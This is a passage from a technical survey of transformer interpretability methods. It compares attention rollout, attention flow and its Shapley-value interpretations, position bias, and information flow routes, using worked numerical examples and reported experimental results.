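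In the three-token example from the last section, the last position has links with capacities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 to the three positions below it. Each of those positions has its own links to the input tokens, and a route can carry only as much as the smaller of its two links allows.

| Route through | Link from the output | Flow to token 1 | Flow to token 2 | Flow to token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
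| Position 1 | 0.1 | min(0.1, 1) = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0.4 | min(0.4, 0.4) = 0.4 | min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 0.5 | min(0.5, 0.1) = 0.1 | min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.3 | min(0.5, 0.6) = 0.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Dividing the totals by their sum gives about 0.33, 0.39 and 0.28, close to rollout's 0.31, 0.39 and 0.30. We can add up the routes here because no two routes to the same token share a link. With more layers, the routes do share links, so an algorithm has to divide the capacity between them.

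The three flows add up to 1.8, although only 1 can leave the output position. Each flow is calculated separately on the whole network, so the same capacity counts towards several tokens.

### Why flow spreads credit more evenly

Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, while flow takes the smallest of them. Suppose the output position has a link of 0.2 to an intermediate position, which has links of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens. Rollout gives the tokens 0.14, 0.04 and 0.02 through this position. Flow gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, because the output position's link limits the first token to 0.2 even though that token's own link is 0.7.

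Extra layers even out the flows further. Take the two-token model from the last section, in which every layer has the matrix rows (0.85, 0.15) and (0.20, 0.80) after averaging with the residual stream. For the output at position 1, the results are:

| Layers | Rollout | Maximum flows | Flows as shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.850, 0.150) | (0.85, 0.15) | (0.850, 0.150) |
| 3 | (0.689, 0.311) | (1.00, 0.45) | (0.690, 0.310) |
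| 6 | (0.604, 0.396) | (1.00, 0.90) | (0.526, 0.474) |
| 12 | (0.574, 0.426) | (1.00, 0.95) | (0.513, 0.487) |

Each layer adds a link of capacity 0.15 from position 1 to position 2, so the flow to token 2 grows by 0.15 per layer. It stops growing at 0.95 because the links into token 2 have a total capacity of 0.15 + 0.80. After 12 layers, the maximum flows from position 2 are also 1.00 and 0.95, so attention flow no longer distinguishes the two positions, although rollout still gives them slightly different rows.

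Abnar and Zuidema saw the same tendency in real models. Flow picked out a set of important tokens without sharp distinctions among them, while rollout was more focused.

### Running costs

For a model with $d$ layers and a text of $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give running times that grow like $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow. Doubling the length of the text therefore makes rollout about 4 times slower and flow up to 16 times slower. With 12 layers and 100 tokens, $dn^2$ is 120,000 and $d^2n^4$ is 14.4 billion.

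Those are upper limits, and running times on short texts are reasonable in practice. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, measured 2.3 seconds for flow and 0.15 seconds for rollout on a ten-word sentence. They list newer algorithms whose running time is almost proportional to the number of links, but still consider the running time significant for long inputs.

### How well the measures match the effect of tokens

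Abnar and Zuidema compared attention flow with rollout and raw attention on subject–verb agreement. They used the six-layer model from the last section, which predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, it has to rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". The model has 8 heads per layer and no causal mask, and it predicts from the final vector of an added classification token. It was right 96% of the time.

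They scored each input token by its input gradient and by *blank-out*, which replaces the token with an "unknown" marker and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer. They measured the rank correlation between these scores and the attention from the classification token on 2,000 test sentences. The last column of the table shows results for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on classifying the sentiment of 100 film-review sentences.

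| Measure | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 3 | Blank-out, top layer | Gradients, top layer | DistilBERT: gradients, top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

In the top layer of the agreement model, both rollout and flow matched the blank-out scores much more closely than raw attention did. Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable than rollout. The gradient comparisons and the middle-layer results support this, but in the top layer the two methods match the blank-out scores almost equally well.

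The raw attention weights in layer 1 ranked the tokens about as well as rollout in the top layer, with correlations of 0.69 for blank-out and 0.53 for gradients. So the experiment shows that raw top-layer attention is a poor guide to token importance, but not that doing better requires tracing attention through all the layers.

The layer 1 figures also suggest that the correlations depend heavily on a single token. In that layer, rollout and flow differ from raw attention only by including the residual stream. Including it raises the classification token's weight on itself and leaves the order of all the other tokens unchanged, yet the correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.32.

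On DistilBERT, all three measures were nearly unrelated to the gradients, so the good results on the agreement task may not hold for other models or tasks. Abnar and Zuidema also tested BERT on pronouns. For "Mary convinced John of [blank] love", only flow agreed with the model's choice between "his" and "her", but this is evidence from a single sentence.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht ran a larger comparison, using BERT-base classifiers for five datasets. They masked the 10% to 90% of tokens that each measure ranked highest in each text. The table shows the average fall in the probability of the original prediction, so a higher number means that the tokens ranked highest by that measure mattered more to the prediction.

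| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow | Flow with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 |
| AG News | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 |

Flow beat rollout on four of the five datasets, but rollout often did worse than raw attention in this comparison. The last column is Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's method, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and uses the positive results as capacities. Connecting flow to the model's output helped, as it did with rollout. On IMDb it helped more than replacing rollout with flow, but on Yelp it helped less.

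### The claim that attention flows are Shapley values

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) gives a theoretical argument in favour of attention flow by connecting it to Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out credit.

Suppose $n$ players work together and any group $S$ of them, called a *coalition*, earns a payoff $v(S)$. The payoff of an empty coalition is zero. To find a player's *Shapley value*, let the players join one at a time, record how much the payoff rises when that player joins, and average this over all possible orders:

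$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_R\big[v(P_R^i\cup\{i\})-v(P_R^i)\big]$$

Here $R$ is an order in which the players join, and $P_R^i$ is the set of players who join before player $i$. The Shapley values add up to the payoff of the full group. A player who never changes the payoff gets zero, and two players who always add the same amount get the same value. If two games are added together, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two games. No other way of dividing the payoff has all these properties.

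When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the players can be tokens and the payoff can be some quality of the prediction, such as the model's confidence. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that Shapley values handle redundant tokens better than leaving out one token at a time. If either of two tokens is enough for a payoff of 1, removing one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both zero, whereas their Shapley values are 0.5 each.

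Shapley values are also unique once the players and payoff are fixed. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky present this as an answer to the objection that different sets of attention weights can explain the same prediction. They prove that raw attention weights, rollout and leave-one-out scores can't be Shapley values, except in degenerate cases.

"Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations" argues that attention flows are Shapley values if all the players come from the same layer. A coalition's payoff is the total flow when all players outside it are blocked. The proof computes a maximum flow once for the whole network and then blocks players. The paper reasons that blocking one node doesn't affect the flow through the others, since nodes in the same layer have no links to one another. Each player then always adds its own outflow to the payoff, so the outflow is its Shapley value.

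### Tokens that compete for capacity

In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) found a mistake in this reasoning. Two tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network even if they are not directly linked.

In their counterexample, a node attends to two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, but the rest of the network attends to that node with a weight of only 0.5. Either token alone can carry a flow of 0.5, and the two together can carry no more than that, because all flow passes through the same link. The first token to join a coalition therefore adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing. Each token comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25.

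A maximum-flow algorithm may still send the whole 0.5 through one token, or divide it into 0.3 and 0.2, because any split that adds up to 0.5 is a maximum flow. The two tokens have identical positions in the network, so an unequal split violates the requirement that equal players get equal values.

The proof depends on what happens to the flow after a player is blocked. If the algorithm has sent everything through token 1, there are two possible sets of payoffs:

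| Coalition | Payoff if the flow is recomputed | Payoff if the original flow is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 |

The outflows are the Shapley values only if the original flow is kept rather than recomputed, and this works only because the payoff then depends on which maximum flow the algorithm found. A different algorithm can produce a different payoff function, so the uniqueness of Shapley values is little help.

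Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that different sets of individual flows often reach the same maximum total flow. They built the same network with its links running forwards and then backwards, which doesn't change the maximum. The individual flows and the resulting token scores differed for every sentence they tried.

### Repairs that hold by definition

Metzger and colleagues repair the claim by returning to a separate maximum flow for each token, as in Abnar and Zuidema's original method. Let $m_i$ be the maximum flow for token $i$ when it has the network to itself. They define the payoff of a coalition as the sum

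$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}m_i$$

Token $i$ adds exactly $m_i$ to the value of any coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is $m_i$. The same argument would work for any list of numbers, including raw attention weights or random numbers. Metzger and colleagues call the result trivial and rely on experiments to show that the flows are useful.

The payoff in this repair also isn't an amount that the network could carry. For the three-token example, it is 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.8, while the real maximum flow to all three tokens together is 1. To get Shapley values for the real flow, we have to recompute the maximum for every coalition:

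| Coalition | Maximum flow |
|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.6 |
| Token 2 | 0.7 |
| Token 3 | 0.5 |
| Tokens 1 and 2 | 0.9 |
| Tokens 1 and 3 | 1.0 |
| Tokens 2 and 3 | 0.9 |
| All three | 1.0 |

Averaging over the six orders gives Shapley values of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Token 2 had a larger separate flow than token 1, but their Shapley values are equal because token 2 shares more of its capacity with the others. Exact values require computing seven maximum flows for three tokens and more than a million for 20, which is impractical for ordinary texts.

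Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep a single flow for the whole network but make it unique by adding a *barrier*, a penalty that grows without limit as the flow on any link approaches zero or full capacity. In Metzger and colleagues' counterexample, the resulting flow gives each token almost 0.25. The barrier is an improvement because it removes the arbitrary choice between maximum flows. However, the payoff of a coalition is again the sum of its members' outflows, so the Shapley property still holds by definition, and the scores needn't match the Shapley values for recomputed flows.

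### Dividing flow and dividing effect

Even a fair division of the flow might not fairly divide the tokens' effect on the output. In the counterexample, suppose the two tokens have transformed values of 4 and 0. With weights of 0.5 each, the node receives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, all of it from the first token. The two tokens' Shapley values for the flow are still 0.25 each, because capacities depend only on the attention weights.

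One of Metzger and colleagues' own examples shows a similar problem. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "John is a good killer", which it judged negative with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji lowered this to 0.10 and made "positive" the most likely answer, but attention flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word. They found some heads that sent all of the flow to the emoji only when they computed it for each head separately.

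They also got more encouraging results with a transformer trained to find truth values that make a logical formula true. They gave it "b or (a and not a)", where the part in brackets can never be true, so only b matters. Flow assigned the tokens in that part much less influence than b, even when the two parts were swapped.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their payoff is the total flow and doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct. They say the total flow reflects the model's confidence, but don't test this. Dividing the effect on a prediction among tokens would require a payoff such as the probability of the answer when only the tokens in the coalition are present. Computing that requires running the model on many altered inputs.

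Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sightline* that a head can attend strongly to a piece of text without using it. They study programs that insert pieces of text into a prompt and must identify which pieces the model used. In one of their examples, the user's query determined the answer, but attention-based methods also reported a delimiter that the model attended to and didn't use. They therefore train their tool on labelled examples to learn which attention accompanies use.

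The guarantee for a player that never changes the payoff is also less useful than it looks. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has flow in one layer and none in the next, the model must have finished extracting its information. But softmax weights are never exactly zero, so without a mask every token has some flow. A very small flow doesn't show that the model has finished with a token either, because Xu and colleagues prove that a piece of text can determine the output even when the model gives it very little attention.

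### Bias towards early tokens in decoders

Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask. They warned that in a decoder, which has one, rollout and flow would both favour tokens near the start of the text.

The size of the bias differs between the two methods. In the earlier example of equal attention without a residual stream, the shares of the three tokens at the last position are:

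| Layers | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.28, 0.11) | (0.50, 0.33, 0.17) |
| 12 | (0.9995, 0.0005, 0.000002) | (0.50, 0.33, 0.17) |

Rollout collapses onto the first token. Flow also gives that token the most weight, but in this example the ratio stays at 3:2:1 from the second layer on because the output position's links limit how much can pass.

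Wu and colleagues prove that with a prefix mask, attention-only rollout converges to the prefix tokens as a group rather than to the first token alone.

Abnar and Zuidema suggest correcting for the number of positions each position can attend to. Metzger and colleagues propose a more precise requirement, which they call *positional independence*. If every permitted link had the same capacity $c$, every token should get a score of $c$, wherever it is in the text.

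With two or more layers and equal capacities, the maximum flow from position $i$ to token $j$ is $(i-j+1)\,c$, with one unit of $c$ for each position from $j$ to $i$. Dividing by $i-j+1$ would therefore meet the requirement. The divisor that Metzger and colleagues print is

$$1+\big(O-(n-m)\big)-m$$

where $O$ is the number of tokens, $m$ is the position of the token being scored and $n$ is the position of the next prediction. The two terms in $m$ cancel, leaving $1+O-n$, so the formula divides every token's flow by the same number and can't correct a bias between positions. It may be a misprint.

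Dividing each flow by $i-j+1$ would change the results a great deal. In the three-token example, the flows of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50, or 0.19, 0.33 and 0.48 as shares of the total. The third token then has the largest flow instead of the smallest.

It isn't clear that the advantage of early tokens should be removed. Part of it may be real, since early tokens have more routes to the output. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, the rollouts with a measured residual weight closely matched both blank-out scores and the gradients mentioned earlier, without dividing out the position bias. A correction that makes every position equal by construction could hide any real influence that early tokens have.

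Attention sinks also bias attention flow. In GPT-2 and DialogPT, a model for conversation, Metzger and colleagues found that the first token had the most flow for every input. For DialogPT, they suggest that training on short Reddit posts may have made the first word unusually important. A sink is a likelier explanation, since GPT-2 has the same bias. If so, flow has the same problem with sinks as plain rollout, and correcting for the number of routes wouldn't solve it.

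Attention flow can still show changes from one prediction to the next. As GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is", the flow shifted strongly towards "profession" when the model predicted "doctor". Each flow calculation took 1.4 to 2.1 seconds on a personal computer.

Metzger and colleagues also extended flow to encoder-decoder models by linking the encoder's final vectors to every decoder layer. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) had already used flow in a translation model to trace attention from the decoder's layers back to the source words.

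### Use on large language models

Maximum flow seems to have been used little, if at all, on large language models since 2025. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's software is for encoder-only models, and they tested it on BERT-base. A 12-layer decoder processing 1,000 tokens already has about 6 million permitted links, and scoring every token separately requires 1,000 maximum-flow calculations on that network.

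The closest recent method is FlowTracer, which Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, applied to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It uses conservation but doesn't compute a maximum flow. Its graph has one node per token, with links taken from attention averaged over the heads in the middle third of the layers. If $W_{ik}$ is the attention that token $k$ gives to an earlier token $i$, the method first computes how much of each token's influence can reach the answer:

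$$h(i)=\sum_{k>i}W_{ik}\,h(k)$$

with $h=1$ for tokens in the answer. It then replaces each link with $W_{ik}h(k)/h(i)$, so that the links leaving any token with a path to the answer add up to 1.

Suppose a token has links of 0.4 to two later tokens, with $h=0.5$ for one and $h=0.1$ for the other. Its own $h$ is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.24, and the new links are 0.83 and 0.17. Most of the flow now goes to the token better connected to the answer. The method multiplies influence along each path, so it is closer to rollout than to maximum flow.

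To test the scores, Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base solve school mathematics problems, then blocked attention to 20% of the tokens while the model regenerated its solutions.

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The ranking contains information about which tokens matter. However, the high-flow tokens were mostly punctuation, line breaks, variable names and mathematical operators, which may attract a lot of attention anyway. The test didn't include a group of tokens chosen by attention weights alone, so it can't show how much the flow calculation contributed.

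## Information flow routes

To find the part of the network that produced a prediction, Ferrando and Voita work backwards from the prediction and drop every link that adds too little to the vector it feeds into. The remaining links are the *information flow routes* for that prediction. The method scores each link by the vector it carries, so the score depends on the values as well as the attention weights. It treats the attention weights as fixed. Rollout and attention flow score every input token but don't identify this part of the network.

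### Tracing back from the prediction

The graph has two nodes for each position in each layer, one for the vector after the attention block and one for the vector after the feed-forward block. The post-attention vector is the sum of the vector already in the residual stream and the contributions $a_{ij}f(x_j)$ from every permitted position through every head. The vector after the feed-forward block is the sum of the post-attention vector and the block's output.

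The search has four steps:

1. Start at the final vector of the position that makes the prediction.
2. Give each vector in that sum an importance score, so that the scores sum to 1.
3. Keep the links that score above a threshold $\tau$.
4. Move down to the nodes at the other end of those links and repeat, until the search reaches the embeddings.

One ordinary run of the model provides all the vectors. For a 15-token prompt, each attention block of GPT-2 small combines 181 vectors at the last position: one from each of 15 positions through each of 12 heads, and one from the residual stream. A threshold of 0.04 keeps at most 24 of them, because 25 scores above 0.04 would sum to more than 1.

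Several heads can link the same two positions, and the method adds up their scores. In their experiments, Ferrando and Voita dropped individual heads' contributions that were below the threshold and rescaled the rest before adding them. This can remove a link that is strong in total. For example, if a position contributes 0.03 through each of 12 heads, its total is 0.36, but a threshold of 0.04 removes all 12 contributions. They report no significant difference between filtering before and after the addition.

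### Scoring a link

The scores come from an earlier method called ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which rates a vector by how close it is to the sum it belongs to. If $y=z_1+\dots+z_m$, then

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j,y)=\max\big(\|y\|_1-\|z_j-y\|_1,\ 0\big)$$

$$\mathrm{importance}(z_j,y)=\frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j,y)}{\sum_k\mathrm{proximity}(z_k,y)}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates.

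For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1), which has a size of 4. The first vector is a distance of 1 from the sum, so its proximity is 3. The second is a distance of 3 from the sum, so its proximity is 1. Their importance scores are therefore 0.75 and 0.25.

Each coordinate contributes separately to a vector's proximity to the sum. If the sum is 1 in some coordinate, a vector with 0.6 there gets a contribution of 0.6. A vector with 1.8 gets only 0.2, because it overshoots by 0.8, and a vector with −0.6 gets −0.6. If the total over all coordinates is negative, the proximity is zero.

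In "Mary Paris who", the vector at position 3 after the small head is (0.851, 1). "Mary" contributes (0.867, 0), "Paris" contributes (−0.016, 0), and the residual stream contributes (0, 1). Their proximities to it are 0.835, 0 and 1, so "Mary" has an importance of 0.455 and the residual stream 0.545. The route therefore includes the link from "Mary" and leaves out the one from "Paris". If the last word is "where" instead, the route includes the link from "Paris" and leaves out the one from "Mary".

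The score also depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Rotating (3, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees preserves their lengths and the angle between them, but changes their scores from 0.75 and 0.25 to 1 and 0. Unlike the ordinary length of a vector, $\|\cdot\|_1$ can change under rotation because it sums the absolute values of the coordinates.

### When contributions cancel

A vector can score zero and still matter a great deal. Suppose three vectors (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1), which has a size of 2:

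| Vector | Distance from the sum | Proximity | Importance | Sum without this vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | (−2, 1) |
| (−2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |

Removing the first vector changes the sum from (1, 1) to (−2, 1). A later head that reads the sign of the first coordinate would do the opposite of what it did before. But the method drops this link and stops tracing where the vector came from. The only link it keeps doesn't account for any of the 1 in the sum's first coordinate.

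If the only vectors in the sum are (3, 0) and (−2, 0), both proximities are zero and the importance formula divides by zero. Something like this could happen at the first token in Llama 2 7B, where a late feed-forward block cancels the extreme values in the residual stream, so the block's output and the residual stream are both far longer than their sum.

### What the threshold measures

The threshold applies to one node at a time, so a surviving link may contribute little to the prediction. If a chain of four links has an importance of 0.05 at every step, a threshold of 0.04 keeps the whole chain in the graph. Rollout would multiply the four numbers and give the chain a share of about 0.000006. The threshold can also remove most of what makes up a node. If 30 links have an importance of 0.03 each, they make up 90% of the node, and the method drops all of them.

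The search also starts from the model's final vector rather than the score of a particular answer. It traces how the model built the whole vector, including the parts that would be there whatever the answer. A researcher who wants to know why the model preferred "Mary" to "John" has to compare the routes for two prompts.

### Tests on two known circuits

Ferrando and Voita compared their routes in GPT-2 small with circuits that other researchers had found by patching, including the circuit for the name task (indirect object identification). For each attention head, they measured the *activation frequency*, the share of prompts in which at least one of the head's links was part of the route.

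The routes consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, but several heads outside it also appeared in nearly every route. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head appeared for prompts with three different names, which have no single right answer. The heads that attend to the previous token were equally active in both kinds of prompt, so they are not specific to the name task, even though patching had included them in the circuit.

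Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds for 50 prompts. They compare this with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automatic search that patches connections one at a time, which makes their method about 100 times faster. The 8-minute figure comes from the paper that introduced ACDC, so the two times may have been measured on different hardware.

Agreement with a known circuit is moderate evidence that the routes find heads the model relies on. Ferrando and Voita didn't disable any heads, so this evidence is only as reliable as the earlier patching experiments. They list the lack of interventions as an advantage, because other heads can compensate when one is disabled. But it also means a route can't show whether the model would have given the same answer without a particular head.

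### The contrast year

The second comparison used the greater-than task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. The researchers who first studied this task patched in activations from prompts where the first year ended in 01. The heads they identified were also among the most important in Ferrando and Voita's routes.

However, those heads were just as active in the routes for the prompts ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita argue that this is expected because a model given "1701" still has to avoid "00". When they used prompts ending in 00 instead, the greater-than heads became less active. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on a contrast that a person has to choose. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) repeats this conclusion and describes the circuit itself as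 changing with the contrast year.

The experiment is less direct than that, because Ferrando and Voita computed routes for both kinds of contrast prompt but didn't repeat the patching with 00. Their explanation is incomplete, since 00 still rules out one continuation (00 itself) and 01 rules out only two.

Another reading is that patching tests something more specific, namely what makes the model's output differ between two particular prompts. A different contrast prompt should then give a different result. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, states that the contrast prompt largely defines the task. For example, if the contrast prompt for the name task replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model scores the right name above a random name, which is different from how it produces the right name.

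The small head shows how both results can be correct. If we run "Mary Paris who" but use the query at position 3 from "Mary Paris where", the first number of the output changes from 0.851 to −0.851. If we take the query from "Paris Paris who" instead, the output stays the same because the two queries are identical. Replacing the query therefore changes the output when the prompts differ in "who" versus "where", but not when they differ only in "Mary" versus "Paris".

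The second interpretation fits the evidence better because it explains why the results change and predicts which heads a given contrast will miss. The fragility of the results is still a problem for anyone who describes "the circuit for greater-than" without naming the contrast used to find it.

### How routes vary in Llama 2

Because the method needs no contrast prompts, Ferrando and Voita could apply it to ordinary text. They ran Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a collection of web pages. At every position, they recorded how important each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward blocks was to the vectors there. They used t-SNE, which places similar lists of numbers close together on a plane, to see which positions had similar patterns of importance. This analysis used the scores of all the links and did not trace a separate route for each prediction.

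Function words such as prepositions and determiners formed clusters by part of speech. Most content words fell into one large mixed cluster, though verbs were somewhat separate from nouns. Ferrando and Voita suggest that the processing of content words depends more on the surrounding text.

The patterns also depended strongly on whether a token was the first piece of a word or a later one. Numbers therefore split into two clusters, one for first digits and one for later digits. The current token's part of speech explained the patterns better than the next token's, but this comparison is somewhat noisy because the next token came from the text, not from the model's own prediction.

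Some heads mattered almost everywhere. Ferrando and Voita call a head a previous-token head if, in at least 70% of cases, more than half of its influence comes from the previous token. Almost all such heads were by far the most important in their layers. Heads that merge the pieces of a word were also among the most important in the lower layers, but only at later pieces, and they had almost no influence at the first piece.

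In most layers, the vector for the first period in a text passed up the residual stream nearly unchanged, because neither attention nor the feed-forward blocks added anything noticeable to it. Later tokens attended to this period as they do to the start token, so it served as a second attention sink. This also happened with the period in "St. Thomas", which doesn't end a sentence.

Other heads were active only for certain kinds of text. Ferrando and Voita repeated the measurements on computer code, arithmetic problems, and sentences in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish. The most important heads for addition were among the least important for web text, and still other heads were important for code and for non-English text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, but a few were active for only one of the two. The heads for non-English text responded to it in general, and none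 was specific to one language.

The output of these heads matches the type of text that activates them. Ferrando and Voita analysed the matrices $W_VW_O$ and found that some code heads promote tokens such as "Xcode" and "filename", while some of the non-English heads promote tokens from several languages but not English.

### Why an average graph can mislead

Because routes vary between inputs, a graph that combines many inputs can contain links that no single input uses together. For the small head, the route for "Mary Paris who" includes the link from position 1 to position 3, and the route for "Mary Paris where" includes the link from position 2 to position 3. A graph averaged over both prompts contains both links, each at 50% frequency. This makes it look as if the head combines the person and the place, though it does so in neither prompt.

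Averaging graphs across prompts can create a path that carried no information in any of them. Suppose that in one prompt, position 2 receives information from position 1, but position 3 receives none from position 2. In another prompt, position 3 receives information from position 2, but position 2 has received none from position 1. The averaged graph then shows a route from position 1 to position 3 through position 2.

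Activation frequencies for individual heads don't show how often two heads appear in the same route. If two heads each appear in 60% of routes, they may appear together in anywhere from 20% to 60% of them. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to count which links occur together or group the prompts before averaging.

### Inspecting a single route

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes open-source software for examining routes one prediction at a time. The software draws each route as a graph, and the user can raise or lower the threshold to see fewer or more links. Clicking on an attention link shows which head contributed most to it, and clicking on a feed-forward block shows which units contributed most.

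For each head, the tool displays the attention pattern next to a map of contributions. The attention weights sum to 1 for each receiving position even if the head does very little there, but the contributions sum to the head's importance at that position, so the map of an unimportant head is nearly blank. The tool can also apply the *logit lens*, which converts any vector in the residual stream into the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there.

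The software supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and users can add other models. Tufanov and colleagues tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters. They present it as a way to generate and check hypotheses, such as whether a model solves a mathematical problem by calculating the answer or recalling it.

### Routes and patching side by side

The most useful comparison of the two methods comes from *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether language models use the same components for the same task in English and Chinese. The first test used the name task in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. Activation frequencies across the model's heads had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese, compared with 0.48 between the English name task and an unrelated English task. Path patching also indicated that the two languages share most of the circuit.

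The routes for two unrelated tasks were still fairly similar (0.48), probably because some heads are active for almost any text. Zhang and colleagues note that the routes tend to be larger than circuits found by patching and to include more of these generic components.

The methods differed more on a second task, in which Qwen2-0.5B had to complete sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" with the verb in the past tense. In Chinese, the verb has the same form in both tenses, so path patching isn't possible because it needs a contrast prompt with a different answer. The routes method works in both languages.

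In English, path patching ranked two heads in layer 19 as most important. These heads promote past-tense words in general, but they don't explain how the model selects the verb. Zhang and colleagues measured what each head writes and identified three heads in layer 21 that copy the verb. Patching gave these copying heads less importance because the contrast prompts contained the same verb in both tenses. In the routes, one of the copying heads was highly active in both languages, while one of the past-tense heads was active mainly in English.

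Zhang and colleagues then disabled each group of heads and measured how far the verbs moved in the model's ranking of possible next tokens:

| Heads disabled | English past-tense verbs | English present-tense verbs | Chinese verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense heads | Little change | Up 83 places | Up 5 places |
| Copying heads | Down 142 places | Down 221 places | Down 202 places |

The copying heads supplied the verb, and the past-tense heads suppressed the wrong tense. This supports the view that patching addresses a narrower question, because contrasting the tenses identified exactly the heads that distinguish them. The Chinese results are less certain because the model's top prediction was correct for only about 26% of the Chinese prompts.

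### Routes over the course of training

Speed matters most when researchers have to analyse many models. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, computed routes for 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B and for the finished model. They used 160 facts, in sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". They sorted the heads by whether each was active across whole sentences, for one type of fact, or for a single fact.

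| Heads | First snapshot | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to one type of fact | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to one fact | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The total for the finished model also includes a few heads that were active mainly for the names of subjects and answers. Almost 60% of the model's 1,024 heads weren't active enough to count in any group.

The general heads stayed fairly stable, but the heads specific to one fact changed a lot. Of the heads that were fact-specific in either the last snapshot (838 billion training tokens) or the finished model (about 2.7 trillion), only about 20% were fact-specific in both. The heads had plenty of time to change between the two, but some of the turnover may also be noise. When an answer is a single token, one link just above the threshold is enough to make a head count as specific to that fact.

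### A benchmark based on interventions

Mueller and colleagues call the routes method non-causal, because it never changes anything in the model. They tested whether it nevertheless finds the components that matter. For each task, they kept a circuit intact and replaced everything outside it with activations from a contrast prompt. They then computed the circuit's faithfulness,

$$f=\frac{m(\mathcal C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

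where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the contrast prompt's answer, $\mathcal C$ is the circuit, $\mathcal N$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything replaced and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75.

They repeated this for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections and measured the average distance of $f$ from 1, so the best score is 0. The last column of the table shows EAP-IG-inputs, a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several mixtures of the original and contrast prompts.

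| Task and model | Random circuit | Routes | EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Name task, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Questions about colours, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

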